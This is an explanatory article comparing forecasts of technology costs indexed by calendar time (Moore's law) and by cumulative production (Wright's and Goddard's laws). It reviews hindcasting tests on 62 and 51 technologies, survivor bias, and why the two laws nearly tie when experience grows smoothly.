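# Forecasting technology by elapsed time or by cumulative production and effort

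## Two ways to index technological progress, and how forecasts are tested

Technological forecasting estimates how cheap or capable a technology will be at a later date. Much of it uses trend extrapolation, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes as fitting a curve to past data and then extending it. The curve's horizontal axis is usually calendar time, and the main alternative is cumulative production or research effort. To forecast the 2040 cost of a technology that has grown cheaper for decades, a forecaster who uses time needs only the date, while one who uses production must also estimate how much more of the technology people will make by then.

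People face the same choice when they set a prior probability for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. They can count past failures in years, researcher-years or computation. When effort is growing fast, the next decade may contain more researcher-years than all the decades before it, so counting researcher-years can make AGI in that decade look much more likely than counting calendar years does.

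### Wright, Moore and Goddard

The effort index comes from aircraft manufacture. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) reports that T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, began in 1922 to study how the cost of an aeroplane varies with the number built. In 1936 he published his finding that the average labour per plane fell by a constant percentage each time the number of planes doubled. The formula is $Y = aX^b$, where $Y$ is the average labour hours per plane over all planes so far, $X$ is the number of planes, $a$ is the hours that the first plane took, and $b$ is a negative constant that sets how steep the decline is.

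GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page of cost guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, has a convenient example. If the first 10 units cost \$100 each on average and each doubling brings the average down to 90% of what it was, the first 20 units average \$90 and the first 40 average \$81. Since 20 units at \$90 come to \$1,800 and the first 10 took \$1,000 of that, units 11 to 20 cost only \$80 each. The average lags behind the cost of current production, and later researchers mostly use the cost of current units instead. That gives the form of Wright's law that matters here:

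$$C = B\,Z^{\omega}$$

$C$ is the cost of one unit after inflation, $Z$ is experience (cumulative production to date), $B$ is the cost when $Z = 1$, and $\omega$ is the experience exponent, which is negative when costs fall. Doubling $Z$ multiplies cost by $2^{\omega}$, so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls per doubling, is $1 - 2^{\omega}$. In the aircraft example in *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964), the eighth plane takes 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. That is a learning rate of 20% and an exponent of about -0.32. The relationship is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, so it is easy to extend.

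Wright's own claim was narrower than the law now named after him. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not new designs. A curve covering fifty years of transistors includes many redesigns. Wright also did not commit to learning as the cause. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) finds that only one of his three explanations clearly involves an organisation learning, while the others could equally describe ordinary economies of scale. The Boston Consulting Group made a bolder claim in 1968, telling clients that all costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative production, without limit. Thompson argues that direct evidence for the learning interpretation has always been weaker than its popularity would suggest.

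The time index takes its name from Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. In the general form, which Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, apply to 53 technologies, unit cost falls exponentially with calendar time, at a rate that differs from one technology to another:

$$C_t = C_0\,e^{\mu t}$$

Here $C_t$ is unit cost in year $t$, $C_0$ is unit cost in the starting year, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\mu$ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost, again negative when costs fall. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that, read literally, the formula makes progress inexorable, because cost depends only on the date and not on anything people control, such as research spending. A less fatalistic reading is that elapsed time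 stands in for experience. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, notes that this would be sensible if whatever prompts improvement simply takes time and does not depend on production. He calls this "learning by thinking", as opposed to learning by doing.

Goddard proposed a third law in 1982, in which cost depends on how much producers make per year and the past does not matter:

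$$C = D\,Q^{\gamma}$$

$Q$ is annual production, $D$ is the cost when $Q = 1$, and $\gamma$ is a negative exponent. Goddard's law describes pure economies of scale. If annual output halves and stays there, the law implies that unit cost jumps by about 32% when $\gamma = -0.40$. Under Wright's law, cost keeps falling, but more slowly, because the factory still adds to cumulative production. Under Moore's law, cost keeps falling at the same rate as before.

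Wright may not have cared much about the distinction between total and annual output. Mishina observes that Wright labelled his axis with the sequence number of the plane and hardly had an alternative, because planes took so long to build and customers ordered so few that monthly output would have been a fraction of an aeroplane. In most later data, the two quantities are hard to tell apart. Cumulative output is the sum of annual output, so when annual output trends upward, both rise together and a regression cannot separate their effects on cost. This problem, called collinearity, is worse when cumulative output is compared with elapsed time.

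### What unit cost leaves out

All three laws describe the cost of "one unit", but what a unit is changes over time. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a transistor in a modern chip, which may perform quite differently from the separate transistors that engineers once soldered in by hand. They accept cost per unit as a crude measure because it applies to beer as well as to computers. They argue that its crudeness should make forecasting harder, so any regularity that still appears is more surprising.

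A price series can greatly understate progress when the product improves. Mishina reports that the US government paid Boeing \$242,200 for the first B-17E bomber and \$144,824 for the last B-17G, a fall of 40%, although Boeing had improved the aircraft vastly in between. A price series can also overstate progress, because a price can fall when a seller accepts a thinner margin, and many records of "costs" actually list prices. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, warn of a bias wherever prices and costs move at different rates, as they typically do when sellers set prices with future learning in mind.

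Experience is partly an estimate too, because records seldom go back to the first unit. Lafond and colleagues assume that production grew at the same average rate before the records began as afterwards. Experience at the start is then the first recorded year's production divided by the growth rate. If a factory made 100 units in that year, the formula gives 400 earlier units at 25% annual growth and 2,000 at 5%. The larger estimate of earlier production for a slow-growing product makes its estimated experience grow more slowly and its estimated exponent steeper.

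### Sahal's identity

Sahal showed in 1979 that the time index and the experience index can describe the same data equally well. The derivation takes three lines. Suppose that cost falls exponentially, as in Moore's law, and that experience grows exponentially at a rate $r$ from a starting level $Z_0$:

$$\ln C = \ln C_0 + \mu t$$

$$\ln Z = \ln Z_0 + r t, \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{\ln Z - \ln Z_0}{r}$$

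$$\ln C = \text{constant} + \frac{\mu}{r}\,\ln Z$$

The last line is Wright's law with the exponent $\omega = \mu / r$. Nothing in the derivation requires that experience cause anything. A technology that improved for reasons wholly unconnected with its production would still trace a perfect experience curve, provided that production happened to grow at a steady rate. (The same substitution yields Goddard's law, since steady exponential growth in annual output makes cumulative output grow at the same rate.)

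Suppose, for example, that the cost of a device falls by 10% a year while experience grows by 30% a year. In logarithms, $\mu = \ln 0.9 = -0.105$ and $r = \ln 1.3 = 0.262$, so $\omega$ is about -0.40 and the learning rate is about 24%. As long as experience keeps growing by 30% a year, forecasts based on elapsed time and forecasts based on cumulative production will give the same future costs.

If the growth of experience drops to 10% a year, Moore's law still implies a 10% fall in cost each year. Under Wright's law, the yearly change in log cost is $-0.40 \times \ln 1.1$, or a fall of about 3.8%. After ten years, the device's cost would be 35% of its present level under Moore's law and 68% under Wright's law.

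Such a slowdown can happen without a fall in output. When output has long been growing by 30% a year, one year's output equals about 30% of all earlier output. If output then stops growing, each year adds the same amount to a larger total, and after about seven years experience is growing by only 10% a year. Nagy and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which solar panel production starts to grow faster. Wright's law then implies that cost will fall faster, while Moore's law implies that it will keep falling at the same rate.

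### Hindcasting

Researchers use hindcasting to find out which law forecasts better without waiting decades. They pick a past year, fit the law only to data up to that year, forecast later costs, which are already known, and record the errors. They then move the starting year forward and repeat the process. Nagy and colleagues fit each law to all the data before the chosen year. Lafond and colleagues use a short moving window, normally six annual observations, which give five year-to-year changes. With a twenty-year record, a window of that size yields 105 forecasts at horizons of one to fourteen years. These forecasts are not independent, because a single bad year spoils many of them. To account for the overlap, Lafond and colleagues simulate many artificial datasets of the same shape and estimate how large the errors should be.

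Nagy and colleagues extend the fitted trend line, so when a technology's current cost is above that line, their forecast drops suddenly in the first year. Lafond and colleagues start from the last observed cost and apply the estimated rate of change.

Both score a forecast by its logarithmic error, which in the convention of Lafond and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{E} = \ln C_{\text{actual}} - \ln C_{\text{forecast}}$$

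A perfect forecast has an error of zero. If the device turns out to cost \$10, forecasts of \$20 and \$5 both have an absolute log error of 0.69, because both are wrong by a factor of two. In dollars, the high forecast's error would be twice as large as the low one's. Logarithms also let researchers pool errors for products whose prices differ a thousandfold.

A forecast from Moore's law needs only past costs and a date, but a forecast from Wright's law also depends on how much production will have taken place by that date. Lafond and colleagues use the actual later production in their hindcasts. This is common practice, and it tests how well experience tracks cost separately from how well anyone can predict production. A real forecaster in the chosen year would have had to guess. With the 24% learning rate of the invented device, someone who expected twice as much cumulative production as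 actually arrived would forecast a cost 24% too low, even if Wright's law were exactly true. Wright's law could therefore do slightly better than Moore's law in a hindcast without doing better in practice.

The advantage of the conditional form is that it can answer "what if" questions, such as how far costs would fall if a government paid for a doubling of production. Lafond and colleagues caution that this works only if experience causes the fall in cost. Causation may also run the other way, since a cheaper product usually sells more. Hindcasting cannot settle this, because any stable association between production and cost can yield accurate hindcasts, whichever drives the other.

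### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Fitting both laws to the whole record and keeping the one with the smaller residuals is simpler but unreliable, because two series that both move steadily for thirty years will fit each other closely even if they are unrelated. Statisticians call this spurious regression. When Lafond and colleagues regressed log cost on log experience, about half of their technologies showed a standard warning sign of it. They switched to relating yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in experience, but acknowledged in a footnote that this is not a good remedy when experience grows as smoothly as it does in their data.

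A closer fit can even make forecasts worse. The economist William Nordhaus combined the two laws in a single equation, with one term for the calendar and another for experience, which sounds like the fair way to let the data decide. Nagy and colleagues found that it fitted the past well and then produced large, erratic forecast errors, and they dropped it from their statistical comparison. The invented device shows how this can happen. Its 10% yearly fall can come entirely from the calendar, entirely from experience, or from any mixture:

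| Part of the past fall put down to the calendar | Experience exponent | Forecast yearly fall if experience keeps growing 30% | Forecast yearly fall if growth drops to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Half | -0.20 | 10% | 6.9% |
| None | -0.40 | 10% | 3.8% |

Every row fits the past perfectly. With real data the fit is never quite perfect, so small chance variations in the record determine which mixture the regression produces, and the forecast depends on that mixture.

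A forecast must at least hold up against data that were not used to choose the curve. Armen Alchian's early work on airframes at the RAND Corporation shows that fitting a curve to one manufacturer may improve accuracy on such data only slightly. According to Colasuonno, curves for the whole industry or for a general type of aircraft missed by 25% on average over the first 1,000 planes, while curves fitted to a particular manufacturer's own past missed by 22%.

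But hindcasting has the same limitation as curve-fitting. Over any period in which experience grew at a steady 30%, the forecasts from all three rows of the table are identical, so they score equally well. Testing whether elapsed time or experience predicts better requires technologies whose production surged, stalled or collapsed, and Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their set of 62 technologies does not include enough of them.

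## The 2013 test on 62 technologies

In 2013 Nagy and three colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, tested the competing laws on the same data. They call their study the first statistically rigorous comparison of its kind. They disagree with a remark by Bill Gates, cited at the start of their paper, that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has spoiled people's expectations. Computing improved fastest in their data, but products such as beer and offshore gas pipelines also improved roughly exponentially.

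### The database

The data come from the Performance Curve Database, which Nagy and his collaborators built at the institute from research articles, government reports and market research. Each of the 62 series gives a product's annual inflation-adjusted price or cost per unit and the quantity produced. The series run for 10 to 39 years and cover chemicals, hardware, energy and other goods. The MIT News account of the study mentions aluminium, manganese, beer, computers, solar cells, aircraft and cars.

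Nagy and colleagues used every data series they could find that kept the same functional unit throughout and had both cost and production figures for at least ten years without a gap. They did not require costs to have fallen. They acknowledged that the figures almost certainly contain significant errors, which they could not measure, but argued that with many independent series, any biases in the database as a whole would be random rather than systematic.

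### Six laws, fitted and scored

The test covered the laws of Moore, Wright and Goddard, a delayed version of Wright's law, and two combinations. All six are equations for the logarithm of unit cost:

| Law | Log of unit cost in year $t$ |
|---|---|
| Moore | $a + b\,t$ |
| Wright | $a + b \log Z_t$ |
| Wright, lagged one year | $a + b \log Z_{t-1}$ |
| Goddard | $a + b \log Q_t$ |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | $a + b \log Q_t + c \log Z_{t-1}$ |
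| Nordhaus | $a + b\,t + c \log Z_t$ |

$Q_t$ is production in year $t$, $Z_t$ is cumulative production through year $t$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants to estimate from the data. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, who had studied cost reduction at a large chemical producer, let cost depend on both the current scale of production and past experience.

At each starting year of the hindcast, Nagy and colleagues estimated the constants by ordinary least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the formula and the logs of all earlier costs. For Wright's law and the other laws with a production term, they used actual production figures.

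Nagy and colleagues excluded Nordhaus's law from the final comparison because its forecasts were erratic, which they attributed to overfitting. They kept the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, although it also has three constants. One possible reason for the difference is that annual production fluctuates enough for a regression to distinguish it from cumulative production, whereas cumulative production and time usually rise together too smoothly to be distinguished. The five remaining laws produced 37,745 errors, or 7,549 each.

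### How the errors grow

A simple average of all these errors would be misleading. Errors are larger for forecasts further ahead. Overlapping forecasts also tend to have similar errors, so counting each as separate evidence would make small differences between the laws look more certain than they are.

Nagy and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of the errors themselves. They looked for a transformation of the error that would grow in a straight line with the forecast horizon, and settled on the square root of the absolute log error, or root error for short. Their model is

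$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{E}|} \approx (\alpha + a_d) + (\beta + b_d)\,h$$

where $h$ is the horizon in years. The intercept $\alpha$ is the initial root error, the slope $\beta$ is its growth per year, and each law has its own pair of values. The terms $a_d$ and $b_d$ raise or lower the line for technology $d$ by the same amount under every law, since some products are harder to forecast whichever law one uses.

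Fitting a separate line for every combination of law and technology would have required 620 parameters. Nagy and colleagues needed only 16 because they treated the adjustments for the technologies as random draws from one bell-shaped distribution. They also let the scatter around the line increase with the expected error, and let the correlation between two errors weaken as their starting years and target years moved apart.

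The intercepts of the five laws all fell between 0.16 and 0.19, and the slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. To turn a root error into a percentage, one squares it and raises 10 to the resulting power, because the paper uses base-10 logarithms. With an intercept of 0.175 and a slope of 0.025, the results are:

| Horizon | Root error | Log error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.200 | 0.040 | 10% |
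| 5 years | 0.300 | 0.090 | 23% |
| 10 years | 0.425 | 0.181 | 52% |
| 20 years | 0.675 | 0.456 | a factor of 2.9 |

If the true cost ten years ahead is \$10, a typical forecast is therefore about \$15 or about \$6.60. The average miss is somewhat larger, because the square of the average root error is smaller than the average of the squared root errors. The 2.5% a year given in the abstract is the growth of the root error, not of the gap between the forecast and the true cost. A forecast that drifted from the true cost by 2.5% a year would be only 28% off after ten years.

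### The ranking

Wright's law produced the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. Nagy and colleagues compared the laws in pairs on the intercept and slope of root error against forecast horizon. Goddard's law had a significantly higher intercept than every other law at the 5% level, so it did worst at short horizons. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen model did worst at long horizons because its root error grew significantly faster than those of Goddard's law and both versions of Wright's law. They attribute this to the model's extra constant, which makes overfitting more likely. On slope, Moore's law was on the borderline of being rejected in favour of Wright's law, and a slightly different set of products could have changed the result either way.

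These differences are small in practice. With the same intercept of 0.175, the lowest and highest slopes imply typical ten-year errors of about 49% and 61%. Errors grew more slowly with the forecast horizon for Moore's law than for the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen model, so the gap between Moore's law and Wright's law is smaller than that. Wright's law also had the advantage of being given the true future production. Trancik, one of the four researchers, told MIT News that some of the proposals did "markedly better than others". The results better support the view of Erin Baker, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts who was not involved in the work. She thought the surprising and useful result was that Wright's law and Moore's law fit past data equally well.

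Nagy and colleagues argue from Goddard's law's poor short-horizon forecasts that cumulative production must contain information that annual production lacks, which suggests a learning effect on top of economies of scale. Moore's law weakens this inference, because it also had a significantly lower intercept than Goddard's law but contains no information about production. Moore's law and Wright's law both use a smooth index, whereas annual production fluctuates with the business cycle. Those fluctuations carry over into Goddard's cost forecasts, so the law could do badly at short horizons even if there were no learning. Nagy and colleagues also infer that economies of scale matter, because Goddard's law was not much worse overall. But annual production rarely fell by much in their data, so they had few chances to see whether costs rise again when the scale of production shrinks.

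The choice of technology affected forecast error about ten times as much as the choice of law. The intercept adjustments for individual technologies ranged from about -0.10 to 0.17, compared with a spread of 0.03 between the laws. If the slope stays at 0.025, moving from the lowest to the highest adjustment raises the typical ten-year error from 28% to a factor of 2.3.

Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest products to forecast, and their costs were among those that changed least. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the costs of beer, sodium and aluminium fell by only about 1% to 4% a year, while the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant improvement in refined cane sugar. Any of the laws will do well on a cost that barely changes, and so would a forecast of no change. Across the 53 improving technologies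 that Farmer and Lafond studied, faster improvement went with larger random fluctuations around the trend. A low average error over the whole database is therefore weak evidence that the laws can forecast a fast-changing technology well.

### Sahal's identity in the data

Nagy and colleagues explain the near-tie by Sahal's identity, which they checked on all 62 technologies. For each one, they estimated how fast cost fell and cumulative production grew per year, and used a separate regression to estimate the exponent of Wright's law. They then plotted the ratio of the first rate to the second against the exponent, and the points lay close to the line where the ratio equals the exponent.

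The algebra was already certain, and the plot adds the empirical finding that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The 2013 paper presents this as a previously unobserved regularity. Exponential fits to individual series ranged from very good to rather poor, partly because many of the series are short and noisy.

The same plot shows that production departed from exponential growth for only a few products, as the researchers acknowledge. The ranking is therefore little evidence of whether Wright's law or Moore's law forecasts better.

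Nagy and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Moore's law may do significantly worse than Wright's law over longer periods, partly because its errors grew slightly faster. They also cite an earlier study, by three of them and another co-author, which found that information technologies had improved faster than exponentially over long spans. Moore's law assumes a constant yearly rate of improvement, so it must eventually fall behind such a trend. Wright's law could keep up if production accelerated too.

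The data on the 62 technologies support this only weakly. No series is longer than 39 years, and the longest are for primary aluminium, primary magnesium, transistors and DRAM, a type of memory chip. Longer series also produce many more forecasts. With the six-observation window that Farmer and Lafond use, a ten-year series gives 10 forecasts and a 39-year series gives 561. The 2013 study used a different window but has the same kind of imbalance, and only the few products with long records can provide errors at horizons of twenty years or more. The separate adjustments for each technology reduce this problem but do not remove it.

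### Survivors and published curves

The database included only products whose cost and output had been recorded for ten years in a row, so anything that firms gave up on after six years is missing. This introduces survivor bias, because the products that lasted long enough may have improved more, or more steadily, than those that did not. The missing products would also have been unusually informative, because the forecasts of the three main laws diverge when production stalls or collapses. Nagy and colleagues regret the shortage of such cases, which their own entry rule partly caused.

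Publication is a second filter on the data, because researchers have more reason to publish an experience curve when costs fall along a neat line. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* traces the database to personal communications and ten publications, including a 2001 survey of learning rates for energy technologies. Lafond and colleagues, who use mostly the same data, acknowledge that curves collected from the literature are not a representative sample of technologies, but they know of no better source.

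The chemical data make the problem worse. Farmer and Lafond classify 43 of the 66 technologies in their closely related collection as chemicals, and they trace the abrupt end of the chemical data to a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The firm was then promoting the experience curve to its clients, so it had a motive to collect good examples, though this doesn't mean it distorted any figures. Many of these series also cover the same few years of the post-war economy. A boom or an oil price that affected one chemical probably affected others, so the 62 series amount to fewer than 62 independent tests. This undermines the argument that biases will cancel out in a large collection.

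The database does contain some failures. In Farmer and Lafond's collection, 13 of the 66 technologies show no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Farmer and Lafond removed these 13 before testing their forecasts. Nagy and colleagues applied no such filter in their earlier test, which included at least one of the 13, refined cane sugar.

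Survivor bias weakens the study's claim that technological progress can be forecast with errors of a known size. The claim applies to products that stayed in production and on record, and someone forecasting a young technology does not yet know whether it will be one of them. The bias affects the comparison between the laws less, because each law was tested on the same surviving products.

### Missing early production and the starting point of a forecast

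Wright's law uses all production to date, but the formula that Nagy and colleagues give adds up production from year 1 of a series and omits earlier output. Suppose that a factory's output has always grown by 5% a year and that it made 100 units in the first recorded year, after 2,000 earlier units. In the second year, its true cumulative production grows by 5%, while a total that starts from the first record more than doubles, from 100 to 205. Even after twenty years of records, the recorded total still grows by 8% a year instead of 5%.

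Such a total rises quickly at first and then slows down, so Wright's law forecasts that costs will also fall more slowly. This could have made its forecasts more accurate by accident. Farmer and Lafond found that at horizons beyond eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than a constant-rate forecast implied, although they had few data at those horizons. Part of the small advantage of Wright's law at long horizons may therefore come from incomplete records rather than from experience.

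The more technical dispute is whether a forecast should start from the fitted trend line, as in the 2013 study, or from the last observed cost. Suppose the trend line for a device has reached \$10 and falls by 10% a year, but the device currently costs \$12. Extending the line gives \$9 for next year, 25% below the current cost. Starting from the last observed cost gives \$10.80. The lower forecast is right if the extra \$2 is temporary, caused by a shortage of materials for example, and the higher one is right if it is permanent.

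Nagy and colleagues kept the trend line because earlier writers had presented the laws that way and because it gave more stable errors. Farmer and Lafond object that it made short-term forecasts less accurate on average and required ad hoc assumptions to pool errors from different horizons. The method also produces an error at a horizon of zero, which appears in the intercepts. An intercept of 0.175 in root error corresponds to a miss of about 7%, and much of that is the distance between the trend line and the latest cost. Because this error is shared by all the laws, it could hide differences between them at short horizons.

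The near-tie does not depend on the trend line. Lafond and colleagues started instead from the last observed cost, added an estimate of early production, and again found Wright's law only slightly ahead. They also cite a conflicting 2008 study, in which Alberth tested forecasts on several datasets and found the experience curve vastly superior to a time trend. But Alberth set the horizon in doublings of cumulative production, from one to six, while the later studies' horizons are in years. A doubling takes a little over two years for a product whose cumulative production grows by 37% a year and about 70 years for one growing by 1%, so the two kinds of test give weight to very different stretches of a technology's history.

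## The 2018 test on 51 technologies and why the two laws tie

In the 2013 test, Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs about equally well, but the test did not establish how large a gap to expect if one of them were true. In 2018, Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies and used a model of how costs change to work out how large the errors should be under each law. Their formulas imply that the two laws would nearly tie on data of this kind even if Wright's law were exactly true.

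### Yearly changes with random shocks

The researchers began with the 53 improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond had studied. They dropped DNA sequencing because they had no production figures for it, and electric ranges because their method could not estimate earlier production when output had not grown. They also left out very long series, which would have supplied a disproportionate share of the forecasts. In all 51 remaining technologies, costs fell and output grew over the whole record, so the set again has few cases where the two laws disagree.

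Both laws become statements about the change in cost from one year to the next:

$$\text{Moore:}\quad \ln C_t - \ln C_{t-1} = \mu + n_t$$

$$\text{Wright:}\quad \ln C_t - \ln C_{t-1} = \omega\,(\ln Z_t - \ln Z_{t-1}) + \eta_t$$

Here $C$ is unit cost and $Z$ is experience, as before, and $n_t$ and $\eta_t$ are random shocks drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The shocks are permanent, whereas in the 2013 model cost tends to return to its trend line. Lafond and colleagues preferred the new form partly because it generally left less of the variation in cost unexplained. They also generally found no sign in statistical tests that cost and experience stay close to a fixed line in the long run.

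The researchers estimated one constant for each law from the five yearly changes in a six-year window. For Moore's law, the estimate of $\mu$ is the average yearly change in log cost. The intermediate costs cancel out, so only the first and last matter. A fall from \$100 to \$60 over five years, for example, gives about -0.10 a year. For Wright's law, they estimated $\omega$ by least squares, which gives more weight to years in which experience grew quickly. The Wright equation has no separate time term, so experience has to account for the whole average fall in cost.

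They then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, starting from the last observed cost. The Moore forecast adds $\mu$ for each year, and the Wright forecast adds $\omega$ times the actual growth in log experience.

### A narrow win with a large advantage

Some products have much more erratic costs than others, so the researchers divided each error by the typical size of the random yearly changes in that product's cost. They used the same divisor for both laws to keep the comparison fair. When they plotted the two laws' errors against each other, the errors had the same sign and similar size in the vast majority of cases. For example, when Moore's law gave a forecast that was far too low, Wright's law usually did too.

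Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall. The difference was visible mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts, and Lafond and colleagues put little weight on it.

Even this narrow win depended on knowing future production. A forecaster who assumes that cumulative production will keep growing at its past rate gets almost the same forecast from both laws. To do better, the forecaster has to foresee a change in production growth, for example from factories already under construction.

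### How large the errors of Moore's law should be

Farmer and Lafond had already derived the expected error for Moore's law in their 2016 paper. If the forecast horizon is $\tau$ years and the forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes, the variance of the log error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E}_{\text{Moore}}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The $\tau$ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance $K^2$, so ten years add $10K^2$, and nobody can avoid this part of the error even with perfect knowledge of the trend.

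The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated trend. That estimate is an average of $m$ changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$. The same error recurs in every year of the forecast, so an error of one percentage point a year becomes about ten points after ten years. Multiplying an error by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$.

With $m = 5$ and $\tau = 10$, future shocks contribute $10K^2$ and the estimated trend contributes $100/5 = 20K^2$. The total is $30K^2$, which is a standard deviation of about $5.5K$. Two-thirds of the variance therefore comes from using such a short window. A longer one helps considerably, as these values for a ten-year forecast show, with $K = 0.1$:

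| Yearly changes used | Variance | Standard deviation of log error | Cost wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $30K^2$ | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| 16 | $16.25K^2$ | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 30 | $13.3K^2$ | 0.37 | 1.44 |
| Trend known exactly | $10K^2$ | 0.32 | 1.37 |

Farmer and Lafond chose a window of five changes because it let them test many forecasts, 6,391 in all, at horizons of up to 20 years. When they tried longer windows, errors fell about as much as the theory predicts, and the longest window in their main comparison, 16 changes, did best. A forecaster who wants the best estimate for one technology should therefore use much more of its history than five changes.

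Researchers don't know $K$ and have to estimate it from the same short window. Five changes sometimes happen to be very similar, which makes the technology look more predictable than it is. When researchers divide errors by the estimated $K$, the average squared result is $(m-1)/(m-3)$ times what the formula above implies. That factor is 2 for five changes but only about 1.07 for thirty.

The formula correctly predicted how errors grow with the horizon, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year when costs fall unusually fast tends to be followed by another. In their extended model, 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. For $m = 5$ and $\tau = 10$, this raises the variance of the forecast error from $30K^2$ to about $51K^2$.

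They chose 63% because it made the model match the forecast errors. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the cost series, the weighted average was only 25%, and they rejected that value for several horizons. They acknowledge that the series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. The extended model therefore describes the size of past forecast errors well, but it is weaker evidence about what caused them.

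### The matching formula for Wright's law

For Wright's law, let $X_i$ be the growth of log experience in year $i$. Lafond and colleagues found that, if future experience is known, the variance of the forecast error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E}_{\text{Wright}}) = \sigma_\eta^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_\eta$ is the standard deviation of the shocks that experience leaves unexplained. As with Moore's law, $\tau$ measures the accumulation of future shocks. The fraction measures the damage from a badly estimated exponent, which depends on how far the forecaster extends the experience curve compared with how much movement in experience there was to learn from.

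Now suppose that experience always grows by the same amount, $r$. The future sum is $\tau r$ and the past sum of squares is $m r^2$, so

$$\frac{(\tau r)^2}{m r^2} = \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The growth rate cancels, and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law with $\sigma_\eta$ in place of $K$. $\sigma_\eta$ and $K$ are also equal here, because steady growth in experience explains none of the variation in yearly cost changes. The two laws therefore give the same forecast with the same expected error.

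When experience fluctuates, the formula can be written as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E}_{\text{Wright}}) = \sigma_\eta^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{r_p^2 + \sigma_x^2}\right)$$

where $r_p$ and $r_f$ are the average past and future growth of log experience, and $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of its past growth. A larger $\sigma_x$ makes the error smaller. This seems odd at first, since erratic production sounds like bad news for a forecaster. But if Wright's law is true, years of unusually fast and slow production are the ones that reveal how strongly cost responds to experience.

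Wright's law should therefore forecast clearly better than Moore's law when production has been erratic or its growth rate changes. For example, the two forecasts for the invented device differ by a factor of almost two after ten years of slower growth in experience.

### Why experience is smooth

There are few such cases in the data because experience is a running total, so a jump in output changes its growth only slightly. A factory whose output grows by 10% a year makes about a tenth of its historical total each year. If output jumps by another 10%, cumulative production grows by about 11% that year instead of 10%.

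Lafond and colleagues worked out how much of the fluctuation remains. They assumed that output grows at an average rate $g$ and that the yearly growth has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$. Over a long period, the variance of growth in experience is approximately

$$\sigma_x^2 \approx \sigma_q^2 \tanh(g/2)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between 0 and 1 for positive numbers, so experience always varies less than output. For small growth rates, $\tanh(g/2)$ is close to $g/2$. If output grows by 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then $\tanh(0.05)$ is about 0.05 and $\sigma_x^2$ is about $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, so the growth of experience has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

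This is more than the single point in the factory example because changes in output persist in the model. After several good years, output stays high relative to the accumulated total until the total catches up. The total grows most smoothly for slow-growing products, because each year's output is a small part of it.

The formula predicted the fluctuations in the actual data fairly well. For beer, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 9.1 percentage points for output and 1.6 for experience. Part of this smoothness in experience comes from the method, because the estimate of production before the records began automatically makes experience grow at output's average rate in the first recorded year.

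### A tie even if Wright's law is true

In the factory example, Wright's law should do only slightly better. With $r_p = r_f = 0.10$ and $\sigma_x = 0.022$, the fraction in the formula is about 0.95. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the variance from estimation falls from 20 to 19 units of $\sigma_\eta^2$. The total variance falls from 30 to 29, so the standard deviation of the error falls by less than 2%.

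Wright's law also benefits from using the actual future production figures. Suppose that experience grows 2.2 percentage points a year faster in the forecast decade than in the past. With an exponent of -0.33, this lowers the forecast cost by about 7%. But if the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical ten-year forecast is still wrong by a factor of 1.73. A 7% improvement is hard to detect among errors that large, especially when the forecasts overlap and share many of the same errors.

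Smooth data should therefore produce a near-tie if Wright's law is true, but also if cost falls with time for reasons unrelated to experience and experience happens to grow steadily. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether the errors were compatible with Wright's law, but not whether a spurious experience curve could have produced the same errors.

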